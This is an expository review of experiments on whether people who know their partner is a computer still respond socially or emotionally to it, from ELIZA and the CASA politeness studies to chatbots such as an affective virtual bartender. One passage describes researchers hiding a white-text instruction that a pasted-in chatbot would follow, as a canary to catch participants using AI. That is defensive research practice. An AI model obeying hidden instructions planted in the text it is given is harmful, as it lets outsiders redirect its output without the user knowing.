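# Whether people who know they are talking to a machine still respond emotionally to it: the experimental evidence

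## What does it mean to know, and how can an experiment test it?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. People often tell chatbots about their troubles, thank them for their help and come away feeling better or worse, although they know that no person is writing back. Researchers have studied such conversations since the 1960s, first with programs that followed hand-written rules and more recently with language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write their own replies. Researchers have used experiments to study two questions that are easy to confuse: whether people respond emotionally at all to something they know is a machine, and whether they respond as strongly as they would to a person.

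### ELIZA and its users

The oldest reports concern ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter linked to the computer, and ELIZA typed back an answer. Its best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the Rogerian school, who mostly turns patients' statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing without patients finding it strange. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose.

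ELIZA searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a template attached to that keyword, and put the pieces into a stock phrase. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, gave the example "It seems that you hate me". The template looked for "you" followed at some point by "me", took the words between them, and produced "What makes you think I hate you". It would have handled any other verb the same way. When ELIZA found no keyword, it typed an empty remark such as "Please go on", or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

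In the conversation Weizenbaum printed as typical, a young woman types that men are all alike, and ELIZA answers "IN WHAT WAY". She says her boyfriend made her come there, and ELIZA answers "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". When she adds that he says she is depressed much of the time, ELIZA answers "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". That sympathetic reply came from a rule that covered the words "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" and "sick".

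Weizenbaum (1967) told the famous story of his secretary and ELIZA in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," he wrote. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, reproduce passages from his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* in which he drew a much bigger conclusion. He described how deeply people became "emotionally involved" with the program, and held that even a very short exposure could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Writers now use the name "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to read more understanding into a computer's words than the program has.

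How much does the story prove? In 1967 Weizenbaum himself described it as an anecdote, and he gave no measurement of what the secretary or anyone else felt. The details also moved about over the years. In the 1967 version she asked to use the program, while in a recording that the podcast 99% Invisible played, Weizenbaum recalled asking her into his office and sitting her down at the keyboard. By 1976 her knowledge had become something he inferred: she had watched him for months and therefore "surely" knew. And her request for privacy may have had more to do with him than with ELIZA. He was watching her type. Someone who has begun to write something personal might well not want her employer to read it, whatever she thinks of the program. (That she had something personal to type would still be interesting, but nobody knows what she typed.)

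Retellings tend to leave out the instructions for a first conversation with DOCTOR. According to Weizenbaum, users were told to imagine a problem of the kind one takes to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and on no account drop the role. Some of the emotion he saw may therefore have been acting.

The printed conversation is also not good evidence of how a real user behaved. Berry and Ciston found hand-edited versions of it in the archives. In one from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father, but in the published text it is her mother. In *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, Shrager (2021) thinks Weizenbaum almost certainly constructed the conversation for publication, or at least heavily edited a real one. The only other transcripts Shrager knows of, and the only ones from real users, come from an experiment that the psychiatrist Gardner Quarton and two colleagues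 published in 1967.

Weizenbaum also observed that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, in a line from his 1966 paper quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. Their behaviour doesn't show how people treat something they take to be a machine, because they, unlike the secretary in Weizenbaum's account, did not know that ELIZA was one. The two observations are often presented together as if they made the same point.

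Weizenbaum proposed experiments in which subjects would believe that a person at another typewriter was answering them, and asked what would happen if the experimenter told them that their partner was a machine. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that such research was ELIZA's whole purpose, and that Weizenbaum never set out to build a chatbot. But the anecdotes about ELIZA became famous, and others ran most of the experiments.

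### Four senses of knowing

Suppose that the secretary did know. The word could mean at least four things.

Knowing can mean having been told that one's partner is a program. This is the easiest sense for experimenters to control, because they do the telling. They usually use a source label, a statement that a message or partner is human or AI, which may be true or false.

A participant who is told she is talking to a machine may not believe it, especially if she has taken part in many psychology studies and has learned to expect tricks.

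Knowing that a chatbot is a program may mean keeping that fact in mind while typing to it. A person can believe it, and say so when asked, yet stop thinking about it halfway through a conversation, as a filmgoer stops thinking about the actors. This is hard to measure because a researcher who interrupts to ask also reminds the person.

Finally, she may believe that the machine has no feelings. This is a belief about what machines are like, and it does not follow from knowing that she is talking to one.

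The case of the biologist Richard Dawkins shows that a person can know they are talking to a machine without keeping it in mind or believing that the machine feels nothing. Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* discusses two essays that Dawkins published in May 2026 about his conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Nobody had deceived Dawkins, and he knew that no person was typing the replies. Yet he wrote that during the conversations "I totally forget that they are machines". He also told Claude that it was conscious, and said that he kept any doubts about this to himself for fear of hurting its feelings.

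A knowing user is someone who has been told that their partner is a machine and believes it. Dawkins fits this definition, and the secretary probably did too. The definition deliberately includes people who forget during the conversation that they are talking to a machine, or who suspect that the program has feelings. Either might explain why a knowing user responds, so excluding these people would remove some of the cases most in need of explanation. The definition also avoids assuming that anyone who responds is deluded. Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023) recount in *Machine Down* that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who studied ELIZA in the late 1960s, took the kinder view that users were applying the ordinary methods by which people make sense of any conversation.

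### Believed source and actual source

A person can mistake a machine for a human or a human for a machine, so the believed source of her partner's words can differ from the actual source. Each source can be human or machine, which gives four possible situations.

| | A machine produces the words | A human produces the words |
|---|---|---|
| **The participant believes in a machine** | Weizenbaum's secretary types to ELIZA | A person secretly writes the replies of a supposed program (Wizard of Oz) |
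| **The participant believes in a human** | A company vice president takes ELIZA for a colleague | A patient answers a doctor's questions |

The vice president and Daniel Bobrow both worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman, an engineering firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *A Turing Test Passed* (2024), a typescript in the Computer History Museum's online archive, contains Bobrow's account of what happened. The vice president came to the computer room one Saturday morning, hoping to use the computer for a demonstration. He found a teletype with a note asking him to type his messages into it, and he mistook a version of ELIZA for Bobrow.

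The top right-hand situation rarely arises by accident, so researchers create it. In a Wizard-of-Oz design, participants believe that they are using a machine while a hidden person writes or selects the replies. The design is named after the wizard in L. Frank Baum's story, a man who works the controls behind a screen. Researchers have used it to test whether a chatbot does as well as a hidden person. Slow typing and spelling mistakes can reveal the operator, and an operator who may only pick from a list of prepared replies is less of a human conversation partner than one who writes freely.

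The two main questions call for different comparisons within this table.

To test whether people who know they are talking to a machine respond emotionally at all, a researcher can truthfully tell every participant that their partner is a program. The researcher then randomly assigns some participants to a friendly version and others to a neutral or hostile one. If the groups end up feeling different, the program's behaviour caused the difference, and knowing that it was a program did not prevent it. Measuring mood before and after a single chatbot conversation is much weaker evidence, because people might feel better just from putting a problem into words or sitting quietly for ten minutes.

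This comparison doesn't show what a human partner would have achieved. To find out, the researcher gives everyone the same message, but labels it as written by a person for half of them and by an AI for the other half. Any difference between the groups is the effect of the belief. But finding no difference would not show that people respond to machines as they do to humans in any interesting sense, since a dull message might leave both groups unmoved.

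It is easy to keep the words the same in a single written message, but much harder in a live conversation. Participants who think they are talking to a person may write more, or more warmly, and so get different replies from the same partner. Part of any difference between them and participants who think they are talking to a machine may then come from the replies.

The most natural comparison, a chatbot against a human professional, cannot isolate the effect of knowing, because the believed source, the words and the setting all differ at once. Slack and Slack (1977), in *Talking to a computer about emotional problems*, gave 32 people two structured interviews, one with a doctor and one with a computer. The computer showed questions on a screen, took typed answers, and then asked people to talk into a microphone about the matters that seemed important, though it understood nothing they said.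 Such a study can still help a clinic choose between the two.

### Measuring a response

An emotional response is a change in feeling, and a social response is behaviour that follows the rules of human conversation, such as politeness or returning a confidence. We know that the secretary asked someone to leave the room, but we can only guess what the secretary felt. Researchers have four kinds of measure, all imperfect.

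Ratings are the most common measure of emotional response. Participants rate their mood or their partner's perceived empathy, meaning how far they felt that the partner understood them, shared their feeling and cared. But they may be embarrassed to admit that a program moved them, or may guess what the experimenter hopes to find. Researchers can also measure emotion less directly from what participants write, by counting personal disclosures or computing a sentiment score, which estimates how positive or negative a text is. However, participants can express feelings they don't have, as DOCTOR's role-playing instructions show. Behaviour, such as how long participants stay or whether they come back, takes some time or effort, but a person may thank a machine out of habit and feel nothing. Bodily measures such as heart rate and sweating are harder to fake, but they show arousal better than they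 show which emotion is behind it.

To compare results measured on different scales, researchers use an effect size, usually written *d*. It is the difference between two averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of the scores. By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Suppose two hundred people write about a bad week and all receive the same reply. Half read that a person wrote it, and half that an AI did. They then rate how understood they feel from 1 to 7. The average is 5.0 with the human label and 4.4 with the AI label, and the spread in each group is 1.2, so *d* is 0.6 divided by 1.2, or 0.5. The two groups still overlap a great deal. If the scores follow a bell curve, about three in ten people with the AI label feel more understood than the average person with the human label. With a hundred people in each group, the plausible range for *d*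 is roughly 0.2 to 0.8. With twenty in each, the range would include zero, so a small study that finds "no difference" may be weak evidence that none exists.

This assumes that participants believed the label. A manipulation check is a question that tests whether they noticed and believed what the experiment told them, in this case "Who wrote the reply?" Suppose that 20 of the 100 people with the AI label answer that a person did, and that these 20 people's ratings average 5.0, the same as in the human-label group. The other 80 must then average 4.25. Among people who believed the label, the gap is 0.75 and *d*, with the same spread, is about 0.6, so including the doubters made the effect of the label look smaller than it was.

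A careful researcher reports the result both with and without the participants who doubted that an AI wrote the reply. Dropping them produces a larger gap, but some of them may have decided that a person wrote the reply *because* it made them feel understood. Leaving them out would then remove the people whom the "AI" reply moved most, and exaggerate the gap.

Participants who are told that their partner is a machine may not believe it. In 1966, Weizenbaum found some people very hard to convince that ELIZA was a program. If a fifth of the participants in an experiment privately suspect a hidden human, much of the emotion that the researcher attributes to people who know they are talking to a machine may come from that fifth. Without a manipulation check that asks participants what they believed, the researcher can't tell how many had doubts.

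## Do people use the manners of human conversation with a computer?

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University, with Youngme Moon and other colleagues, ran a series of experiments in which participants had little reason to suspect a hidden human. Many of the participants used a simple program on a desktop computer, without the free conversation that ELIZA offered. The researchers concluded that people still follow the rules they follow with one another, such as being polite or answering a personal disclosure with one of their own. They called this idea "computers are social actors", or CASA.

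In each experiment, the researchers took a reliable finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the experiment again (Shechtman and Horowitz, *Media Inequality in Conversation*, 2003). For example, people find praise more believable from a third party than from the person being praised. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (Nass, Steuer and colleagues, 1993) found that people who were used to computers judged a computer's praise by the same rule, and treated different voices as different speakers. People also tend to like others who resemble them. *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995) tested this on 48 people, using computers with a dominant or a submissive manner, and concluded that people respond to such personalities as they would to human ones.

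### Politeness to a desktop computer

The best-known experiment concerns politeness. Reeves and Nass (1996) illustrate the rule behind it with a hypothetical phone call about their own book. If one of them called a reader to ask how she liked it, she would probably say it was fine, but she might be less positive if someone else called.

In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people are as considerate to a computer that asks about itself as they are to a person who does the same. Thirty Stanford undergraduates took part in the first study, ten in each of three groups. The team had first reported the experiment in 1994. Heyselaar (2023) later repeated it from the original scripts and describes each step in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*.

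The session began with a lesson. A computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and the student marked how much of each they already knew. The instructions said the computer was picking the facts to suit the student from a stock of a thousand, but everyone saw the same 20 in the same order. The researchers told this story so that the students would feel they were dealing with the computer and not just reading from it.

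The students then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions, which the computer marked. It told every student that they had answered the same 8 questions correctly. With each mark, it displayed praise for its own teaching, such as "this computer performed extremely well". This praise made it clear that a polite answer would be a favourable one.

Finally, the students rated the lesson and the marking. They all indicated how well the same 21 adjectives, such as "competent", "fun" and "warm", described them. Ten students did this on the computer that had just taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten with pencil and paper.

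On the combined scale, the students' ratings averaged 5.6 when given on the computer that had taught them and 4.5 when given on the other one. Ratings given on paper were also less positive than those given on the original machine. Someone who thinks that a computer has no feelings to hurt should give the same ratings in all three places. Ratings on the original machine also varied less from student to student. The researchers had predicted this because they thought people telling white lies give more uniform answers than people being honest. A second study, with 30 people and a computer that used a voice, produced the same pattern.

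In the text version, the computer had very few human traits that might prompt the students to be polite. It had no face or voice, called itself "this computer" and never "I", and used no words that hinted at emotions.

The difference between the two computers corresponds to a *d* of about 1.6, which is very large, but with ten people in each group the plausible range is roughly 0.6 to 2.6. The students knew that a computer had taught them, so the result is direct evidence about whether people respond to something they know is a machine. However, the response was social, and nobody measured whether the students felt anything for the computer.

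Reeves and Nass concluded from experiments like this one that people's dealings with computers, television and new media are social and natural, "just like interactions in real life". In a review of their book, *The Media Equation*, Dourish accepted the results but doubted that they supported this conclusion, and called the evidence "intriguing but still unconvincing". In one of the book's experiments, some participants watched news on one television and entertainment on another, while others watched both on a single set. Those with the "specialist" sets rated the same news as more informative and the same entertainment as more enjoyable. This doesn't clearly show that they treated the televisions as people, because people may also expect more of a specialist shop or magazine.

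### Returning a computer's confidences

People can be polite without meaning it, but telling a secret is riskier. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) studied whether a computer could persuade people to do it. When people confide in each other, they usually follow two rules: they respond to one disclosure with another, and they move gradually from small matters to private ones.

Moon's first experiment applied both rules to a computer that interviewed people. The computer could offer some information about itself before asking a question, and it could work up to intimate questions gradually. Each technique made people more likely to reveal intimate things. Because a desktop computer has no private life, it can only offer information about things like its hardware or how people use it.

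In the second experiment, participants first had such an exchange with a computer and then did a puzzle on paper. Half then returned to the same computer and half went to a different one. Either way, the computer showed them 20 products. Those who returned to the computer they had confided in said they were more likely to buy the products, and they liked the computer more.

People in the first experiment might have said more because they had a clearer idea of what to say, rather than for a social reason. A question about someone's disappointments is rather vague, and the statement before it gave an example of the kind of answer the interviewer wanted. The second experiment's result is harder to explain this way because the products were the same on both machines, but familiarity may partly explain it, since people had already spent time at one of the computers. Both experiments, like the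 politeness study, compared ways of using a computer, so neither shows whether people would have confided more in a human interviewer.

### The politeness effect fails to return

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands. 74 of them rated the computer on the machine that had taught them, and 58 on an identical machine next door. There was no paper group. This time the average rating was 5.7 in both groups (*d* = −0.03), and the spread of ratings was about the same.

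With this many people, the plausible range for *d* is about −0.4 to 0.3. People may still be slightly polite to computers, but the effect is nowhere near as large as the original one. The original figure may also have been too high. With ten people in each group, only a very large difference can be distinguished from chance, so small experiments that report an effect tend to exaggerate it.

Heyselaar suggests that the novelty wore off. The Stanford students used computers every day, but mostly to write documents and email. A computer that taught them, marked their answers and commented on its own performance was new to them, but by 2022 it was unremarkable.

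This explanation contradicts the original theory. Reeves and Nass argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living things, and mostly people, behaved socially, so people respond automatically to anything that gives similar signals. They expected this of everyone, whatever their age or knowledge of computers. Thirty years is far too short for brains to evolve a different reaction, so if the response can fade within a generation, it depends on experience in a way they said it did not.

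Heyselaar did not test novelty directly, though, by giving some participants a familiar machine and others an unfamiliar one. The argument rests on earlier studies, which found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. These results fit the argument only loosely, because few people can have been used to chatbots in 2003, and it is not clear that robots became ordinary between 2016 and 2021.

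Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants were polite on both computers because they thought the first would see whatever they typed into the second, since people now assume that computers share everything through the internet. The averages are compatible with this, as both Dutch groups rated the computer about as highly as the polite group at Stanford had. But the two studies tested different students in different countries, and the students in Nijmegen may simply have liked a lesson on American culture.

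Those who still defend the theory reply that a desktop quiz is a poor guide to how people treat chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that chatbots and language models are still emerging technology, and that they show more advanced social cues than a desktop computer could. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people will keep responding to chatbots in the future. Heyselaar already accepts the point about newness, and predicts that people will stop responding to chatbots too once they are used to them. If the richer cues are what matters, people should keep responding however familiar chatbots become.

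Other researchers have revised the theory. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) summarises a version in which people who deal with machines often enough develop separate habits for them, which gradually replace the habits they learned with humans. This sounds plausible, but it makes the theory much harder to refute. Politeness to a computer would count as a human habit and rudeness as a machine habit, and the theory doesn't predict which to expect.

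*One size fits all?* (2026) adapted a task that measures how considerate people are to one another for use with robots, but participants still treated robots less considerately than they treat humans. This is evidence against the claim that people treat machines just like people, though it doesn't rule out that they treat machines with some consideration.

### How people write to a machine and to a person

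Shechtman and Horowitz tested the stronger claim using conversation. They gave 130 students a puzzle in which survivors of a plane crash in the desert must rank twelve objects, such as a torch and a litre of water, by usefulness. Each student then discussed the ranking by text with a partner. Half believed the partner was a computer program, and half believed it was a student in the next room. For each object, the student typed a comment and received a reply that argued for moving the object up or down. The replies came from the same prepared script in both groups.

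The researchers counted what they called relationship statements, in which a student did something to or for the partner beyond discussing the desert. These included complimenting the partner, asking for an opinion, giving way, giving orders and revealing something personal. They also counted hostile remarks.

| Average per student | Told "a computer program" | Told "a person" |
|---|---|---|
| Words per comment | 27.9 | 34.9 |
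| Seconds spent on each comment | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Relationship and hostile statements in the whole conversation | 2.8 | 11.9 |

The difference in length is medium-sized, with a *d* of about 0.55, and the differences in relationship and hostile statements are larger, with a *d* of about 1.2. Two coders who did not know what the students believed guessed it correctly from the transcripts nearly 79 per cent of the time.

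In some conversations the script was bossy ("Put it higher"). Students with assertive personalities made nearly three hostile remarks each on average when they thought the words came from a person. Equally assertive students who thought the same words came from a program stayed calm.

Because the script was the same, the wording of the replies cannot explain these gaps. Shechtman and Horowitz also asked the students about their suspicions and, of the 142 who began, excluded ten who doubted that their partner was human and two who doubted that it was a program. The figures therefore cover only people who believed what they had been told.

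The average of 2.8 relationship statements to the program may partly reflect how statements were counted, rather than sociability. "You should rank the water above the flashlight" counted as a relationship statement because it gives advice, and it is hard to discuss a ranking for long without giving such advice. The students' comments about the objects themselves looked much the same whether they believed their partner was a person or a program.

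Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) saw a similar difference in interviews. Participants did more to manage the impression they made when they thought the interviewer was a human rather than a computer. They did this by deferring to the interviewer or trying to engage or appease them.

Conversations outside the laboratory show the same pattern on some measures. Hill, Ford and Farreras (2015) compared 100 instant-messaging conversations between people with 100 conversations that people had with Cleverbot, a public chatbot. People sent Cleverbot shorter messages, with a narrower vocabulary and more swearing, but they kept the conversation going for longer. Nobody had assigned these people to talk to a chatbot or a friend, so the swearing may reflect who visits Cleverbot and why as much as how people speak to machines, since many people insult chatbots for fun to see how they respond.

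Mou and Xu (2017), in *The media inequality*, avoided part of this problem by comparing the same people in both situations. Six users of the Chinese messaging service WeChat shared their first conversations with a human acquaintance and with Little Ice, a Microsoft chatbot with the persona of a lively 17-year-old girl. Both conversations took place before the users heard of the study. Students at a Chinese university each read one user's pair of conversations and rated the user's personality in each. Across 245 sets of ratings, the users came across as more open, agreeable, outgoing and conscientious with the human, and as revealing more about themselves.

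Only six people wrote the conversations, so the study is smaller than the number of student raters suggests. The occasions for talking to the human and to the chatbot also differed. Some users had met the human through work or study, and one, an entrepreneur, talked about his company, which would make anyone seem more conscientious than teasing a chatbot would.

Mou and Xu's six users revealed less to the chatbot than to people, although there is a good argument for expecting the opposite. A machine does not judge or gossip, so people might tell it things that they would hide from an acquaintance. Mou and Xu discuss the idea that the fear of judgement disappears with such a listener. More recently, PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* described research in which people opened up more to a chatbot when it was introduced as human. Feeling safe from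 judgement may help some people to talk, but in these two studies it did not outweigh whatever people gain from a human listener.

In conversation, speakers tend to pick up each other's sentence structures. *Who Accommodates Whom?* reports that earlier researchers found people did this more with a computer than with a human partner. Those researchers thought people copied the computer's phrasing to make sure it understood them, because they believed it had a limited grasp of language. Copying for that reason requires no warmth toward the machine. It may also be less common with language models, whose fluent writing makes such help seem unnecessary.

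So people may copy a machine's sentences and discuss a task with it much as they would with anyone else, yet not compliment it, confide in it or quarrel with it as they would with a human. Whether a chatbot's friendly or hostile tone can lead people to do some of these things is a separate question.

### Does a tone used with ChatGPT carry over to people?

If people are ruder to machines, they might fall into the habit and be ruder to each other. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) tested a short-term version of this idea in *How Human Is AI?*. They asked 200 working Americans who supervised other people to imagine working for a toy company whose product had led to health complaints. The participants had ChatGPT draft a public statement, then asked it twice to improve the draft.

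The researchers randomly assigned the tone of these requests. One group had to express anger, another had to blame ChatGPT and say it should be ashamed of its work, a third had to praise it and say it could be proud, and the rest stayed neutral. All the participants then used their assigned tone to ask ChatGPT for advice on whether the company should warn its customers if the warning might destroy the company.

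Afterwards each participant answered an email from an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who admitted to having forgotten an important test of a new product. Participants had to write the reply themselves, as they would in real life. To catch anyone using a chatbot, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious", which a person would not see but a chatbot would follow if the task was pasted into it. The researchers excluded the 19 replies that contained the word.

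Two raters scored the 151 remaining emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which tone each writer had used with ChatGPT. Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT averaged 2.21 for negative emotion, against 1.38 for people who had praised it (*d* of about 0.7). Emails from those who had blamed it also scored higher for hostility (2.08 against 1.21) and disappointment (2.78 against 1.61).

Bernays and colleagues report differences between people who blamed ChatGPT and people who praised it, but none between people who blamed it and people who used a neutral tone. Blaming ChatGPT may have made people harsher to Jamie, or praising it may have made them kinder. The comparison therefore doesn't quite show what the paper concludes, that people become more hostile to others after blaming ChatGPT.

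Nor was tone the only thing that differed between the groups. Separate raters judged that ChatGPT improved its drafts more after praise than after neutral requests, with averages of 3.70 and 2.84 on a five-point scale. Blame brought no significant improvement over neutral requests. People who had praised ChatGPT may therefore have turned to Jamie's email in a better mood because their work had gone well. (How tone affected ChatGPT's advice about warning customers is less clear, because the paper's abstract and its results section disagree.)

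Most importantly, the participants blamed or praised ChatGPT because the researchers told them to, and nobody measured whether they felt angry, disappointed or pleased while they did it. People who have just spent several minutes writing reproaches also have plenty ready when they get an email from an employee who forgot a safety test.

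## Do people's feelings and words follow a chatbot's emotional tone?

Some experiments varied a program's emotional tone and asked its users, who knew it was a machine, how they felt. Their answers are more direct evidence of feeling than polite ratings or harsh emails, which are poor evidence of what the writer felt.

### An apology from the computer that caused the trouble

*This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (Klein, Moon and Picard, 1999) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which the researchers used a computer to annoy people and then to soothe them. They published a fuller account in 2002.

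Researchers told 70 people they would test a new web-based game and might win 100 dollars. Each person played for five minutes. For half of them, the character on the screen kept freezing while the clock ran on, as if the internet connection were failing.

The computer then gave each person one of three questionnaires about the game. The first had only closed questions, none about feelings. The second let people describe any problems and how they felt, but did not respond to what they wrote. The third, the supportive one, asked mostly the same questions as the second but also replied when people reported how frustrated they were. It told very frustrated people that "it sounds like you felt really frustrated playing this game", asked whether that was about right, and offered a sentence of sympathy to match. It added that the computer "apologizes to you for its part in giving you a crummy experience".

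Finally, everyone played again, this time without delays. They had to play for three minutes and could go on for up to 20. The researchers had made the game dull and offered no reward for continuing, so they took longer play as a sign that people felt better about the computer. People who had received the supportive replies played longer than either of the other groups. Those whose first game had kept freezing played for an average of about 16 minutes after the supportive questionnaire, 12 after the one that ignored feelings, and 9 after the one that let people complain but did not respond to their complaints.

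Klein and colleagues concluded that a computer can undo some of the bad feeling it causes. The time people spent playing fits this conclusion, but their ratings add little support, because they reported about the same frustration whichever questionnaire they had answered. The supportive replies also led to longer play among people whose first game had run smoothly and who had less frustration to relieve. These people may have liked the computer more, or felt they should be generous to it in return. Either would still be a response to a machine's kind words, though not necessarily relief from frustration.

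The experiment also does not show which part of the reply mattered, because the reply combined listening, a chance to correct the computer, sympathy and an apology. In *Towards investigating effective affective dialogue strategies*, Bertrand, Nothdurft and colleagues criticise the experiment for not separating these parts.

Sympathy from a machine can also backfire. *The effectiveness of social agents in reducing user frustration* (2006) describes an on-screen character that reacted to people's facial expressions while they browsed a shopping website. The character helped moderately frustrated people, but very frustrated people often said it made things worse.

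### How the Affect Listener chose its replies

Klein's computer prompted people to report how frustrated they were, but in free conversation a program has to estimate a user's mood from what the user types. The Affect Listener did this with word lists and rules. Marcin Skowron of the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence and his colleagues built this chatbot, and in most of the experiments it played the bartender in an online bar, where a conversation can move easily from ordering a drink to personal matters.

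Skowron, Pirker and colleagues (2011) describe how the program worked in *No Peanuts! Affective Cues for the Virtual Bartender*. It first classified each message by type, such as a greeting, a question or a drink order. It then looked up the words in two dictionaries of emotional language and gave the message two scores, one from +1 to +5 for positive emotion and one from −1 to −5 for negative emotion. A score of +1 or −1 meant that it had found no emotion of that kind. The word "love" scored +4, which rose to +5 with an exclamation mark and changed to −3 with a negation. "I have a problem at work" scored −3 for negative emotion and +1 for positive.

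Next, the program generated several possible replies and picked one. Some came from scripts triggered by particular emotions. A negative score of −5, for instance, could produce "are you disappointed? ... if it is my fault, i am really sorry", whatever the user was upset about. Each kind of emotional trigger worked only once in a conversation, so that users would not notice a pattern. For other messages, the program could use nearly 15,000 text patterns with prepared answers, much like ELIZA's templates.

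The scripts also helped when the program could not produce a sensible answer, because it could respond to the emotion in a message and ignore the subject. For example, if it could not interpret a message that contained a swear word, it might tell the user that they looked like a decent person and ask them to swear less.

Skowron's team gave each version of the program a different affective profile, meaning a consistent emotional manner. In the last step, the software adjusted the tone of most of the possible replies by adding, removing or replacing emotional words and emoticons (Skowron, Rank and colleagues, 2014, *Applying a Text-Based Affective Dialogue System in Psychological Research*). For the hostile profile, it removed phrases containing words such as "glad", "welcome" and "please".

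The researchers could therefore change the program's manner while leaving most of the software unchanged. The program could also hold a short conversation well enough that, in a separate comparison, users rated it about as highly as a hidden human operator.

### Friendly, neutral and hostile bartenders

In the profile study, 91 people each had three seven-minute conversations, one each with a friendly, a neutral and a hostile version of the bartender. Krenn, Schreitter and Skowron (2012) report in *Sex differences in the evaluation of and communication with conversational agents* that the participants were Polish, wrote in English and could log on whenever and wherever they liked.

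The friendly bartender was polite and supportive, and looked for things it had in common with the customer. The hostile one was confrontational and focused on their differences. The neutral one was professional, kept to the job and did not respond to expressions of emotion.

The participants knew the bartender was artificial. They also had little reason to suspect a hidden person, because the researchers added no pauses to imitate thinking or typing.

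After the conversations, the participants rated each one and said how far it had changed their feelings for better or worse. *Zooming in* (Skowron, Rank and colleagues, 2017) reports that the friendly version of the bartender produced more positive change and the hostile version more negative change. These were the largest effects in the study. The bartender's manner also affected how much people enjoyed the chat, whether they felt an emotional connection and whether they wanted to talk to the bartender again.

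Their wording changed too. People used fewer positive emotion words, more anger-related words and fewer expressions of agreement, such as "ok" and "yes", with the hostile bartender than with the friendly one. Their messages to the hostile bartender also received less positive sentiment scores. They used more cheerful emoticons, made more statements and asked fewer yes-or-no questions with the friendly bartender. Skowron and colleagues suggest that people may have told the friendly bartender more about themselves and questioned it less.

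People wrote about the same number of words and messages to all three bartenders, and replied just as quickly. If the hostile bartender had made them sulk or lose interest, they might have typed less.

This is good evidence that people who know they are talking to a program can still respond to it emotionally. The bartender's manner had much less effect on participants' ratings of how realistic and coherent the conversation was than on their other ratings. This suggests that they didn't simply mark the hostile bartender down on everything because they disliked it.

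But each participant met all three bartenders, and the differences between them were easy to notice, so some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected and reported it. Such guesses are less likely to have affected their choice of words.

However, a person's words can follow a program's tone even if their mood doesn't. A bartender who finds fault with customers gives them less to agree with and more to object to. Someone who types "no, that's stupid" to a rude program may be angry or just playing along, and a sentiment score can't distinguish the two. The wording and the ratings are more convincing together than either alone because they have different weaknesses.

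The friendly bartender also differed from the neutral one in more than warmth, since it responded to expressions of emotion while the neutral one ignored them. People may have felt better because the program was nice, or because it reacted to what they said about their feelings. The study by Klein and colleagues has much the same problem, since the computer that let people complain never acknowledged the complaints.

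Men and women may also react differently to hostility. Krenn and colleagues analysed these conversations along with those from the comparison with a human operator. Men and women differed mainly in how they rated and wrote to the hostile bartender, and differed little or not at all with the friendly and neutral versions. An average for everyone may therefore hide different reactions to a hostile machine.

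In *Activating Humans with Humor* (2009), Dybala, Ptaszynski and Rzepka, from another laboratory, compared a chatbot that made jokes with a similar one that did not. Users wrote more positively to the one that joked.

None of the participants believed they were talking to a human, so the profile study cannot show how the bartender's effect compares with a person's.

### A bartender with a bad experience to share

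The profile study varied the program's manner, while the scenario study varied the kind of conversation it tried to have. Seventy-five people each had three seven-minute chats, again knowing that their partner was artificial. One chat was ordinary bar talk, and another imitated two strangers getting to know each other. The third was modelled on what psychologists call the social sharing of emotion, in which people tell each other about events that moved them. To start this off, the bartender described a bad "personal experience" of its own.

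Skowron and colleagues found that people wrote more and faster in the conversation about bad experiences than in the other two. They also wrote less positively. The researchers measured this partly with a dictionary of English words that people had rated for how pleasant, how emotionally arousing and how suggestive of being in control they were. Participants' words scored lower on all three ratings in this conversation, with the largest effect on pleasantness.

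Participants rated the three conversations about the same for enjoyment, realism, coherence and emotional connection, with no significant differences. It apparently did not bother them that a program was describing a personal experience it could not have had.

*Affect and Social Processes in Online Communication* (2013) concludes from the wording and pattern of the conversations that the program created a situation in which people shared emotions. This is a reasonable description of what the participants did. People often answer one story of misfortune with another, and the participants seem to have followed that custom with a machine, as people did with Moon's computer.

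It is weaker evidence that the participants felt anything. Someone describing a bad day has to use unpleasant words, even if the day no longer upsets them. And as in Moon's experiment, people may have written more because the computer's example gave them a clearer idea of what to say.

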